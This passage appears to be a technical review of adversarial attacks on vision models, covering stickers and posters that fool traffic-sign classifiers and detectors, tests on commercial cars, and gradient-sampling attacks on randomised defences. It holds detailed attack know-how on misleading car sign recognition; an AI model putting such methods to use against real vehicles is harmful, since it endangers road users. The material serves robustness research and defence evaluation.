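A perturbation with these three colours scores 0.67. A colour on the list scores zero because one of its distances is zero. Minimising the penalty therefore moves each colour towards a printable one. Each colour counts once, however many pixels it fills.

The product is very sensitive to scale. With thirty printable colours at a typical distance of 0.5, it is about one billionth, but on a 0–255 scale it is about 10⁶³. The published objective has no separate weight for the NPS, so anyone reimplementing it has to choose the scale carefully or add a weight.

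The last step replaces the single image with a collection of pictures xᵢ of the sign:

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + 𝔼ᵢ[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)]

The alignment function Tᵢ positions the stickers on the sign in each picture. If the sign in picture i is half as wide and leans by 10 degrees, Tᵢ shrinks and tilts the stickers to match. The gradient passes back through this warp as it did through the turtle's rendering.

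Some of the pictures are photographs of signs at different distances, at different angles and in different light. Software adds further variety by cropping at random, changing the brightness and applying spatial transformations. The photographs show clean signs, and software pastes in the stickers. Real shadows and camera noise therefore affect the sign in the picture but not the pasted stickers, and the photographs do not show how a printed sticker reflects light.

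### What the photographs cost

Using photographs reduces r in the formula N × K × (c + r) to almost nothing, because the attacker only has to warp the stickers, not render a scene. Each step still needs K passes, and someone now has to take the photographs and mark the position of the sign in each.

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, describe this work for a similar attack. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, took five frames from each video and marked the sign's eight corners by hand, which makes 880 corners in 110 frames. They used 60 of the frames for the optimisation and kept the rest for validation and testing. Each step averaged the gradient over all 60, and a run took hundreds or thousands of steps. If marking a frame takes a minute, the marking takes nearly two hours. If a pass takes 100 milliseconds, 1,000 steps take 100 minutes. (Both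 times are guesses, for scale only.)

An attacker can reuse the marked frames for any design or target class on the same kind of sign, but needs new photographs for a different kind of object. Every new perturbation also needs its own passes.

### Whether synthetic changes are enough

Athalye and colleagues relied on simulated transformations alone. Eykholt and colleagues objected that such transformations "may miss physical effects", because real lighting, cameras and viewpoints are hard to model.

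There is little evidence for this objection. The RP2 experiments did not include a sticker optimised on synthetic changes alone, so they can't show how much the photographs added. The turtle worked in 82 of 100 photographs, although its optimisation used no real images. In support of the objection, Yuan and Zhang's warped flat pictures gave badly wrong estimates of how real patches would perform at close range and steep angles, which is the kind of error Eykholt and colleagues had in mind.

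The RP2 team later moved closer to Athalye and colleagues' approach. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) stopped using photographs to capture rotation and instead rotated and moved the sign at random in software. They explained that aligning the perturbation with varied photographs had made the method too complex.

Simulation also takes work. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) used EOT to make stop signs that a detector mistook for other objects. In *Talk Proposal* (2019), the same group wrote that EOT is straightforward for someone who already knows how to model the real transformations accurately, but that more often they had to repeatedly design, make and test the object.

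Eykholt and colleagues argued that synthetic transformations have shortcomings, but they did not test this. Later authors sometimes treat the matter as settled. Etim and Szefer (2025), for example, write in *Adversarial Universal Stickers* that RP2 demonstrated these shortcomings. Their own experiment pasted stickers onto three Street View images. Synthetic changes are probably enough for rotation, scale and position, which are easy to model. Photographs may still help with light and camera effects, but a fair test would need two stickers that differed only in the images used to make them.

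### Lab and road tests of RP2

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two small classifiers they had trained. LISA-CNN recognises 17 types of American sign with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, reaches 95.7%.

In the lab test they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions. At 5 feet the angle ranged from 0° to 60°, and at 25 to 40 feet the camera faced the sign directly. A photograph counted only if the classifier recognised a clean sign from the same position. For the road test they fixed a phone to a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove towards it at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. In both tests they cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it.

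| Classifier | Alteration | True sign and target | Lab photographs | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Poster over the whole sign | Stop, Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Stickers, abstract blocks | Stop, Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| LISA-CNN | Stickers, graffiti words | Stop, Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 | – |
| LISA-CNN | Poster changing only the arrow | Right Turn, Stop | 11 of 15 | – |
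| GTSRB-CNN | Stickers, abstract blocks | Stop, Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

The often-quoted 100% for the abstract stickers comes from 15 photographs. If each photograph were an independent trial, a sticker that worked 85% of the time would fool the classifier in all 15 about one time in eleven, so the lab and road results may reflect the same underlying success rate. Some of the lab successes were also narrow. For example, at 5 feet and 45°, LISA-CNN assigned a probability of 0.37 to the target class and 0.31 to the stop sign class.

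RP2 also worked on other objects. Inception v3 classified a microwave with one sticker on it as a phone in 9 of 10 photographs, and a mug with a sticker on it as a cash machine in 10 of 14.

The hand cropping made the attack easier. With random cropping that kept most or all of the sign in the picture, the abstract stickers produced the target class 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still gave some wrong answer in 90% of cases, and GTSRB-CNN in 100%. The exact framing therefore mattered a good deal for a targeted attack, but much less for an attacker who would accept any error.

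### The dispute over detectors

A car's camera captures whole scenes rather than cropped signs, so the car needs a detector to find each object, draw a box around it and label it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the RP2 tests. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found altered signs about as reliably as ordinary ones.

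Lu and colleagues attributed the result to cropping. Cropping tightly around a sign and resizing the image to a standard size removes most of the effect of distance and much of the effect of angle, so the stickers were tested under less variation than the test positions suggest. A detector's boxes are inaccurate, so the pattern is shifted and rescaled when it reaches the labelling stage. A detector may also use the sign's surroundings. The RP2 classifiers worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, where changing a few pixels could affect the output more.

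They also found it puzzling that a network would make the same error across a range of angles and distances, and thought it simpler to suppose that the cropping had removed that variation. The turtle weakens this argument for angles, since one texture produced the same error from nearly all sides, but not for distances, which barely changed.

In the experiment, stickers designed for another kind of model did not work against detectors. This result did not establish that detectors were safe from stickers designed for them, and Lu and colleagues did not claim that it did.

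By December 2017 both groups had fooled detectors. Lu and colleagues printed three full-sign patterns, all of which worked reliably when software pasted them into video. On a real sign, two of them fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third worked better, though they suspected that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped. Its optimization ran for a large, fixed number of steps, whereas the other two stopped once the pattern fooled the detector in 90% of the validation images. The extra steps on a robust loss seem to have strengthened the physical attack, whereas extra steps on a standard loss had weakened it in Kurakin and colleagues' printed photographs. However, the extra steps also made the pattern far more conspicuous, and three signs are a very small sample.

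The RP2 team first announced posters and stickers that fooled YOLO in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) and gave the full results in 2018. YOLO v2 divides the scene into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to lower the sign's score in all 1,805 boxes, because a high score in any one of them is enough for a detection. Eykholt and colleagues therefore minimised the highest stop-sign score in any box, averaged over the different views. Their early perturbations failed as soon as the sign moved within the picture, much as Lu and colleagues had predicted, so the team added random positions.

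These are the shares of video frames in which the detector missed the sign, filmed from 30 feet inwards:

| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (attacked directly) | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 (attacked directly) | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (same objects) | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN (same objects) | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

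The figures count every frame without a detection, including any in which the detector would have missed a clean sign. The Faster R-CNN implementation also reported only objects scoring above 80%, a high threshold that makes a sign easier to hide. Even so, the direct attacks contradict the claim that no physical object could fool a detector. The stickers' outdoor success rate fell to 18.9% on a second detector, which suggests that attacks on cars may work less well, since an attacker usually can't inspect a car's model.

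### A test on a real car

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tried this on the sign-recognition system of a production car. They had no access to its model, so they optimised altered speed limit signs against their own classifier and hoped the errors would carry over. Before starting, they expected that fewer than 5% would.

They drew fresh random transformations at every step and found that 32 per step gave results similar to 256. Over 3,000 steps, using 32 takes 96,000 passes instead of 768,000. Each sign took one to four minutes.

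The researchers first showed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television, because printing each one and driving past it would have taken far longer. They photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at angles of up to 45° and ran the photographs through a second classifier. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the usable views, and the researchers chose by hand which of these to print.

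Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap, at 30 to 70 km/h and in changing daylight. An attack counted as a success if the car displayed the target speed or its recognition system froze for about a minute, and as a failure if the car ignored the sign.

The 40% applies only to signs that had passed both the television test and the manual selection. It is unknown how many of the other 1,400 would have worked. At one to four minutes each, the 1,500 candidates took 25 to 100 hours to generate on one machine, or less on several. For an attack on an unknown model, the number of candidates can therefore affect the total computation as much as the number of transformations per step.

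### How well academic attacks carry over to commercial cars

Results from one car are weak evidence about cars in general. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They reproduced three attacks that hide signs: the detector version of RP2 and two later ones, SIB and FTE. They optimised each attack against two public detectors, printed the results and drove past them three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

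Of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, two worked, or 6.67%. In the original papers, the three attacks transferred to unfamiliar models 51.6% of the time on average. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the older one is based mostly on video frames and the newer one on whole drives past a sign. Still, 28 of the 30 combinations failed on all three runs. The two that worked did so every time, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. One used RP2, which had an original transfer rate of 18.9% (see the table above).

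The way cars store past detections may be part of the explanation. Eykholt and colleagues had assumed that a car would take a majority vote over several frames, so fooling 85% of them would be enough. When Wang and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot, three of the cars still acted on the sign. In such a car, one clear detection during the approach is enough to defeat a hiding attack.

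Wang and colleagues estimate the effect by dividing the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and store the sign. If the attack succeeds in stretch j with probability fⱼ, then

success over the whole approach = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m, where m = d/(v·t).

Here d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the car needs to store a detection. At 30 mph a car covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds. An attack that works 85% of the time in every stretch would succeed in 69% of approaches if t is one second, but in only 23% if t is a quarter of a second. The formula treats the stretches as independent, so the true rate would be higher if an attack tends to work on some approaches and fail on others.

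Averaged over a range of speeds and storage times, the estimates are far below the usual frame counts, even for the detectors that the attacks were designed against:

| Attack | Frames with the sign hidden | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in practically every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Such an attack can still have a low mean loss, like the sharp sticker that failed at one angle in ten, but the stretch where it fails is enough for a car with this kind of memory to detect the sign. A worst-case loss would therefore suit a hiding attack better.

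Memory can't explain all the failures, however. All six attacks failed on the one car that showed no sign of memory, and the only car that any attack fooled had one. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own models probably account for much of the gap.

Memory helps an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. By the same kind of estimate, SIB's fake signs succeed 64.2% of the time on unfamiliar detectors, compared with 12.4% for its attacks that hide real signs. Extra robustness may then add very little. For example, using separate patterns for short and long distances raised the success rate of RP2's fake signs from under 70% to over 80% of frames, but the estimated success rate over a whole approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

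In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design pictures that look like logos or graffiti but that a car's recognition system classifies as traffic signs. They report a 97% success rate on the commercial systems of two car brands, and that these images need fewer EOT iterations than earlier attacks to become robust. Academic success rates have carried over poorly to commercial systems for attacks that hide signs but very well, on a smaller set of cars, for attacks that fake them.

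### A current example with four samples

In December 2025, Ji and colleagues described an attack that places a thin ring-shaped patch around the border of a traffic sign. The ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, and a generator network produces the patch. To limit the computation needed for sampling, the robust loss averages over only four random transformations, which rotate the image by up to 15°, rescale it by up to 10% and vary its brightness and contrast.

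The paper's formula for compute multiplies both the generator's work and the classifier's by the number of transformations. But in its algorithm, the generator runs once per image, and only the classifier processes all four transformed copies. If the two networks took equal time and nothing else took any, going from one sample to four would multiply the computing time by 2.5 instead of 4.

The physical test used cropped phone photographs of signs printed on A4 paper, taken in daylight from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at angles of up to 15°. The patches caused errors in 78.3% of cases on the classifier they were made for, and in 43.3% to 51.7% on three others. The success rate fell as the distance grew.

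These conditions were much easier than those on a road. A sign as wide as an A4 sheet, seen from 1.5 metres, looks about as big as a full-size stop sign from 5.4 metres, whereas the RP2 lab test went out to 40 feet (12 metres). The only patches printed were also those that had already worked on the digital images and had carried over best to other models. The 78.3% is therefore best compared with a digital success rate close to 100%, rather than the 84% that the method reached on this classifier across all test images.

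Their ablation varied the width of the ring to see how it affected the attack. Wider rings worked better but hid more of the sign. They did not vary the number of samples, so it is unknown whether two would have done as well as four, or whether eight would have raised the 78.3%.

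## Randomised classifiers: how many sampled transformations are enough

Ji and colleagues averaged over four transformations per step and tested no other number. Testing other numbers is slow for physical attacks, because each new setting requires another round of printing and photographing. It is much easier on classifiers that randomly transform their own inputs, which some developers build as a defence. Before classifying an image, the model might resize it by a random amount, blur it or add noise, which is meant to spoil a perturbation tuned to one exact file.

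*Obfuscated Gradients* assumes that the attacker knows the whole defence, including how likely each transformation is, but not which one the classifier will draw. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign is in a similar position, because they know roughly how cameras will see it but not the exact angle or light. In both cases one perturbation has to work across many transformations, so the attacker uses EOT to minimise the loss averaged over those transformations.

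The digital version allows more controlled experiments. The attacker can sample from the exact distribution that the classifier uses, so a poor simulation of the camera cannot be the reason an attack fails. Researchers can also vary K alone and repeat the test on thousands of images with fresh random draws.

Some of these findings do not carry over to physical objects. Extra samples make the gradient more precise for the simulated transformations, but they can't correct inaccurate lighting in the simulation. The perturbations in these experiments are faint changes to every pixel, and most of the attacks are untargeted. Some defences also train the model so that different random draws give conflicting gradients, and there is no reason to expect such conflict from ordinary changes of viewpoint. The relation between K and the gradient's error holds in both settings, but a value of K that was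 enough for a randomised classifier may be too high or too low for a sticker.

### The error of an averaged gradient

Let g₁ to g_K be the gradients under K independently sampled transformations, and let μ be the true mean gradient over all transformations. V is the average squared distance between a single sampled gradient and μ:

V = 𝔼‖g − μ‖²

The attacker uses the average ĝ = (1/K) Σₖ gₖ. Writing vₖ for gₖ − μ, the squared error of this average is

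‖ĝ − μ‖² = (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢ·vⱼ

The double sum has K terms in which i and j are the same, and each of these averages V. The other terms average zero, because the samples are independent and each v has a mean of zero. That leaves

𝔼‖ĝ − μ‖² = K·V / K² = V/K

The typical error is the square root of this. Suppose V is 36 and μ has length 1:

| K | Mean squared error, V/K | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
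| 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and therefore four times as many passes. At K = 4, the error is three times as long as the gradient the attacker is trying to measure, and the two are equal in length at K = 36.

The important quantity is the error relative to the length of μ, which is V/(K‖μ‖²) when squared. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) use this ratio in *DIGN* to analyse a defence that adds random noise to each image and trains small extra modules inside the network to cope with it. They took 32 noisy versions of each of 100 images and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting gradients, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for gradients at right angles. The average was 0.43 with noise alone and 0.00095 with the trained modules added.

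If the gradients have similar lengths, an average cosine of c makes V/‖μ‖² about (1 − c)/c. This ratio is 1.3 for noise alone, so two samples bring the error below the length of the mean gradient. For the trained defence the ratio is about 1,050, so by this rough estimate an attacker needs nearly 800 times as many samples for the same relative precision. Fewer may be enough, because errors at different steps partly cancel.

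### Measured returns

*DRIFT* describes a defence that passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, and trains the filters to give conflicting gradients. These are the accuracies of a defended ImageNet classifier under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Largest change per pixel | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
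| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

Going from 10 to 20 samples lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at the smallest perturbation size and about six at the largest. One of the paper's main tests used only five samples, and this classifier's accuracy at 4/255 was 64.2%, compared with 38.6% in the table with 20 samples.

Random sampling may also waste computation against this defence. If the choice of filter is the defence's only randomness, the attacker can run each of the four filters once and get the exact mean gradient from four passes. Five random draws miss at least one filter about 77% of the time. The paper does not test an attack that runs every filter, which could be stronger than the 20-sample attack and would need a fifth of the computation.

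Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, measured running time as well. They studied purifiers, which try to clean perturbations out of an image before a classifier sees it. Their attack runs 40 steps through a small, fast purifier based on an image-generating diffusion model. They then tested the finished images on other purifiers that the attack had never used. Here higher success rates mean a stronger attack:

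| K | Passes | Time per image | No purifier | Mean filter | JPEG compression | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.2 min | 69.0% | 86.6% | 67.4% | 49.0% |
| 5 | 200 | 2.3 min | 87.6% | 94.2% | 82.2% | 63.6% |
| 10 | 400 | 21.4 min | 89.2% | 95.4% | 84.8% | 67.4% |

Five samples took barely longer than one because they ran in parallel. Ten did not fit in memory, and the running time rose more than ninefold to 21.4 minutes, about what ten samples would take one after another. The success rate rose by one to four points. Running two batches of five and adding their gradients should take less than five minutes, so most of the extra time comes from how the samples were scheduled. The success rates are for attacks transferred from one purifier to another, and a direct attack might level off at a different number of samples.

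In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) attacked networks with random noise in their weights or activations. They argue that such networks have a rugged loss landscape, so the gradient at one exact image is a poor guide even after averaging out the randomness. Their attack therefore also averages the gradient over m slightly noisy copies of the image. With n random draws of the network for each copy, each attack step takes m × n passes through the network.

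They tried values from 1 to 32 for both numbers and found that gains levelled off once both reached 16, or 256 passes per step. The table below shows the accuracies of four defences of this kind, one per column, under ten-step attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Averaging per step | PNI | L2P | SE-SNN | WCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 58.9% | 46.6% | 72.0% |
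| 16 network draws | 49.1% | 54.4% | 39.5% | 58.4% |
| 16 noisy copies | 48.7% | 55.0% | 39.7% | 61.1% |
| Both (256 passes) | 34.8% | 47.2% | 21.3% | 53.3% |

Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude that extra network draws can't replace the noisy copies. But they tested at most 32 draws without the copies, while the combined attack used 256 passes. A fair comparison would give plain EOT 256 draws.

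### Why the gains level off at different points

The ratio V/‖μ‖² explains part of the difference. A few samples are enough when their gradients mostly agree, but the attack keeps improving with more samples when the gradients conflict. Without its final filtering stage, the defence of Ye and colleagues fell from 74.9% accuracy against an attack using 5 samples to 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30, so 30 samples were not enough to show how low its accuracy could go.

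With the filtering stage, accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 79.7% as the number of samples rose from 5 to 30, and it levelled off after 10. This is weak evidence of robustness because the range tested is narrow. The attack may already have been as strong as more samples could make it, but going from 20 samples to 30 reduces the typical error in the gradient estimate by only 18%. If the gradients still conflict as strongly as they did without the filter, an attack would need hundreds of samples to lower accuracy much further.

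The size of the perturbation matters too, as the *DRIFT* figures show. With a very small limit, the attack fails on many images however accurate the gradient is. The number of steps also affects the result, because an attack with many small steps averages over transformations across steps. This may be why Morgulis and colleagues, who ran 3,000 steps, found 32 samples about as good as 256.

An attack can also stop improving for reasons other than sampling error. Anyone testing a defence should therefore raise K and N until accuracy stops falling, then try a different loss or optimiser before concluding that the attack has reached its limit.

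### A stronger attack with the same number of samples

The clearest example is *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022), which starts with BaRT, a defence that applies a series of random transformations in random order. Some of these have no usable gradient, so BaRT's developers had tested it with small neural networks that imitated the transformations and supplied the missing gradients.

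The networks imitated the transformations poorly. Each output pixel depended only on pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks could not reproduce a crop, which moves pixels much further. In a rebuilt version of BaRT that used only differentiable transformations, accuracy was 65.3% under an attack with the imitated gradients and 26.1% with the exact ones. Ignoring the transformations on the backward pass also worked better than imitating them, reducing accuracy to 41.3%. Averaging more samples would not have fixed the imitated gradients, because it reduces only their random error, V/K, and not their systematic error.

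Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this type that they could. It draws on 33 kinds of differentiable transformation, with strengths tuned by an automated search, and averages the classifier's probabilities over 20 transformed copies of each image. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel:

| Attack | Accuracy on Imagenette | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (limit 8/255) |
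|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| Standard EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| Their attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

AutoAttack, a widely used set of benchmark attacks, did badly here partly because it usually stops as soon as the classifier makes one mistake, and a random classifier may make that mistake by chance. The gap between standard EOT and the new attack is very large on Imagenette and small on CIFAR-10, so how much a weak attack overstates robustness can depend on the dataset.

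Both EOT and the new attack used ten samples per step on Imagenette. The new attack's first change was to the loss. Standard EOT computes the cross-entropy for each transformed copy and then averages the results. This scales each copy's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. A copy with p = 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01 and a copy with p = 0.1 gets 0.9, so one or two copies can dominate an average of ten. The new attack first averages the logits, which are the raw class scores before the model turns them into probabilities. It then maximises the highest wrong score minus the true class's score, which gives every copy equal weight. Cross-entropy did about as well when applied to averaged logits, so averaging before computing the loss seems to have mattered more than the choice of loss formula.

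The second change was the skip-gradient method, which others had developed to make attacks carry over between models. The classifier has shortcut connections that bypass some of its layers, and the method halves the gradient that flows through the bypassed layers. This makes gradients from different transformations more similar.

The third was the optimiser. Plain PGD uses only the current step's gradient, while the new attack moves along the average of six running totals of past gradients, each fading at a different rate. Past steps used different random transformations, so averaging their gradients acts like a larger sample without extra passes, although the older gradients are slightly out of date.

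Accuracy fell to 23% with the new optimiser and the old loss, but only to 51% with the new loss and the skip-gradient method without running totals. The optimiser therefore contributed the most. All three together reduced accuracy to 6.34%.

They also varied the steps and samples for attacks without the new optimiser. The first three columns of results use ten samples per step, and the last three use 200 steps:

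| Loss | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EOT | 82.3% | 73.4% | 71.7% | 74.8% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| Cross-entropy on averaged probabilities | 82.4% | 71.1% | 65.1% | 73.8% | 70.7% | 68.5% |
| New loss on averaged logits | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% | 70.7% | 66.6% | 62.5% |
| New loss with skip-gradient method | 80.1% | 63.8% | 51.7% | 66.9% | 62.6% | 59.6% |

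Standard EOT gained nothing from four times as many samples. The columns for 200 steps and K = 10 show two runs of the same setting that differ by up to about a point, so the slight rise at K = 20 probably means little. The other three attacks all improved with K. A researcher who had tested only standard EOT would have seen the defence's accuracy level off above 70% as either the steps or K increased, and might have called the defence robust.

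### How a biased gradient can help

The attacks also differ in how they sample transformations. Standard EOT draws a new set and order for each of the ten copies. The other attacks use one set and order for all ten copies in a step and vary only the strength of each transformation and whether to apply it. Sharing one set and order within each step alone lowered accuracy under standard EOT from 70.79% to 51.44%. This accounts for about 19 of the 64 points between the baseline and the full attack, and every comparison with the baseline in the last table includes this effect.

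Within a step, the shared order biases the gradient towards changes that work for that order. An estimate's mean squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, so a small bias can be worth accepting if it reduces the variance enough. In the earlier example, the unbiased estimate from four samples had a typical error of 3. An estimate with a bias of 1 and a random error of 1.5 would have a total error of √(1 + 2.25), or about 1.8.

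Sitawarin and colleagues measured a drop in variance from 0.97 to 0.94 on the signs of the gradients, where every entry is +1 or −1 and the variance can hardly exceed 1. This small drop matters because the share of the signed gradient that the copies have in common is 1 minus the variance, so it roughly doubled, from 3% to 6%. By the V/‖μ‖² ratio, the attacker then needs about half as many samples to find the copies' common direction.

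However, that direction is specific to one order, so all ten copies share the resulting error, and more samples within the step cannot reduce it. Ten different orders would give a better estimate of the overall mean gradient at a single step. The shared order probably works because each step draws a new one, so the bias changes direction between steps and largely cancels. The errors from the turtle's reused views, by contrast, lasted for several steps. No experiment isolates this explanation. The shared order also saves time because the computer can apply each transformation to the whole batch at once.

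### Cost as a defence

If randomness forces the attacker to make K times as many passes, the extra computation might itself protect the model. Ye and colleagues nearly make this argument when they treat the number of samples as a computational burden that their defence puts on the attacker.

Past defences give little support to it. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues used EOT against two randomised defences newly presented at a leading conference. One randomly resized and padded each image, and the other randomised the network's internal activations. The attacks reduced both to 0% accuracy. In the tests in *DRIFT*, an attack with 40 steps and five samples per step reduced BaRT's accuracy to between 5% and 11% on four classifiers. That attack takes 200 passes, or two seconds at 10 milliseconds a pass.

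The defender can also end up using more computation than the attacker. The Imagenette defence classifies 20 copies of every image it receives. The strongest attack on it takes more than 1,000 steps of ten samples each, or over 10,000 passes, but runs only once per perturbation. If a forward computation counts as half a pass, the defender has used as much computation as the attacker after about 1,000 images.

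The defence of Ye and colleagues is much better in this respect, since it makes one prediction per image and takes 1.36 milliseconds instead of 1.04. If an attacker used 1,050 samples at each of 20 steps, at about 2.7 milliseconds a pass, one image would take roughly a minute, which would deter few attackers. The 9,000 test images in the paper would take about six days. The time needed for sampling may therefore discourage thorough testing more than it discourages attacks.

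A stronger claim is that the random gradients have no useful direction in common. A single small perturbation can raise the average loss by at most about ε‖μ‖₁, where ‖μ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the mean gradient μ. If the gradients cancel almost completely, even an attacker who knew μ exactly would gain little. That would be real robustness, whereas a defence that only makes μ hard to estimate delays the attacker. Accuracy kept falling as K rose for *DRIFT* and for the unfiltered version of the other defence, which suggests that at least part of their protection is delay.

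Ye and colleagues also removed the noise from their unfiltered defence, and its accuracy under attack fell from 70.0% to 37.4%, below the 47.0% of the original model without the extra modules. The comparison is a little unfair because the modules had learned to work with noisy images, but it suggests that nearly all the added robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the noise.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how much the accuracy of a diffusion-based purifier depends on the attacker not knowing its random numbers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 71.9% under PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT. It dropped to 23.7% when they gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier would use. They conclude that most of the apparent robustness comes from masked gradients and that much of it remains under EOT.

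This conclusion depends on what the attacker can know. An attacker with the random numbers can tailor the perturbation to a single draw, while EOT has the harder task of finding one that works across many draws, so even a perfect EOT attack might not get near 23.7%. That figure is relevant if the random numbers are predictable or the defender reuses them. Physical attacks have no real equivalent, because nobody who prints a sticker can know the exact angle and light of every future photograph.

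### Training on sampled attacks

Developers can also use EOT to generate perturbations for adversarial training. For an ordinary classifier, ten PGD steps usually produce perturbations close to the strongest known. Sitawarin and colleagues used 50 steps of their new attack to train their randomised defence. With their default of ten samples per step, this takes 500 passes per perturbation, fifty times as many as ten-step PGD on an ordinary classifier.

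| Defence | Imagenette, no attack | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |

On Imagenette, the extra computation gave almost no benefit. The attack needs more than 1,000 steps to reach full strength, so training with 50 steps gave the model only weak perturbations to learn from. The researchers lacked the resources to train with 1,000 steps. In the earlier example of five million perturbations at 10 milliseconds a pass, ordinary adversarial training took about six days of serial computation. With 500 passes per perturbation it would take more than nine months, and with 10,000 about sixteen years. On CIFAR-10, where even standard EOT is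 fairly strong, training helped considerably but did not match the ordinary method.

The same problem may affect Ye and colleagues' defence, which they trained against a ten-step attack with four samples per step. If its gradients conflict as much as their measurements suggest, the error in a four-sample average is about sixteen times as large as the mean gradient by the end of training. In that case, the model may have learned partly to confuse a four-sample attack. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 76.1%, compared with 47.0% for the model it started from. That would be a large gain if it held up, but so far only its developers have tested it, with 20 samples per step in the main experiments.

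## Filtering one gradient in place of sampling many transformations

Each sampled transformation requires another pass through the model. An attacker could skip most of those passes if the gradient for one view were enough to estimate the gradients for nearby views. Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021) try this for small shifts, rotations and changes of scale in *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator*. They compute one gradient per step, blur it, and use the result to estimate the mean gradient that EOT gets by sampling. They report a higher success rate than EOT in a hundredth of the time, but they compared their method with a weak EOT attack.

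### Averaging over shifts as a blur

The method extends an idea from Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. They wanted perturbations made on one classifier to fool other classifiers, including defended ones. They expected a perturbation that survives small shifts of the image to depend less on the quirks of the first classifier, so they maximised a weighted sum of losses over shifted images:

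Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ J(Tᵢⱼ(x), y)

Here Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels along one axis and j along the other, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of that shift. With shifts of up to 7 pixels either way along each axis, there are 15 × 15 = 225 shifted images. To get the exact gradient, the attacker would run all 225 through the model, shift each gradient back to align with the original image, and take the weighted sum.

Dong and colleagues assume instead that the gradient at every shifted image is roughly the same, pixel for pixel, as the gradient g at the original. The attacker then needs only one pass. They still move copies of g by the different amounts and average them, which is the same as convolving g with a small grid of weights, called a kernel:

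Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ(g) = W * g

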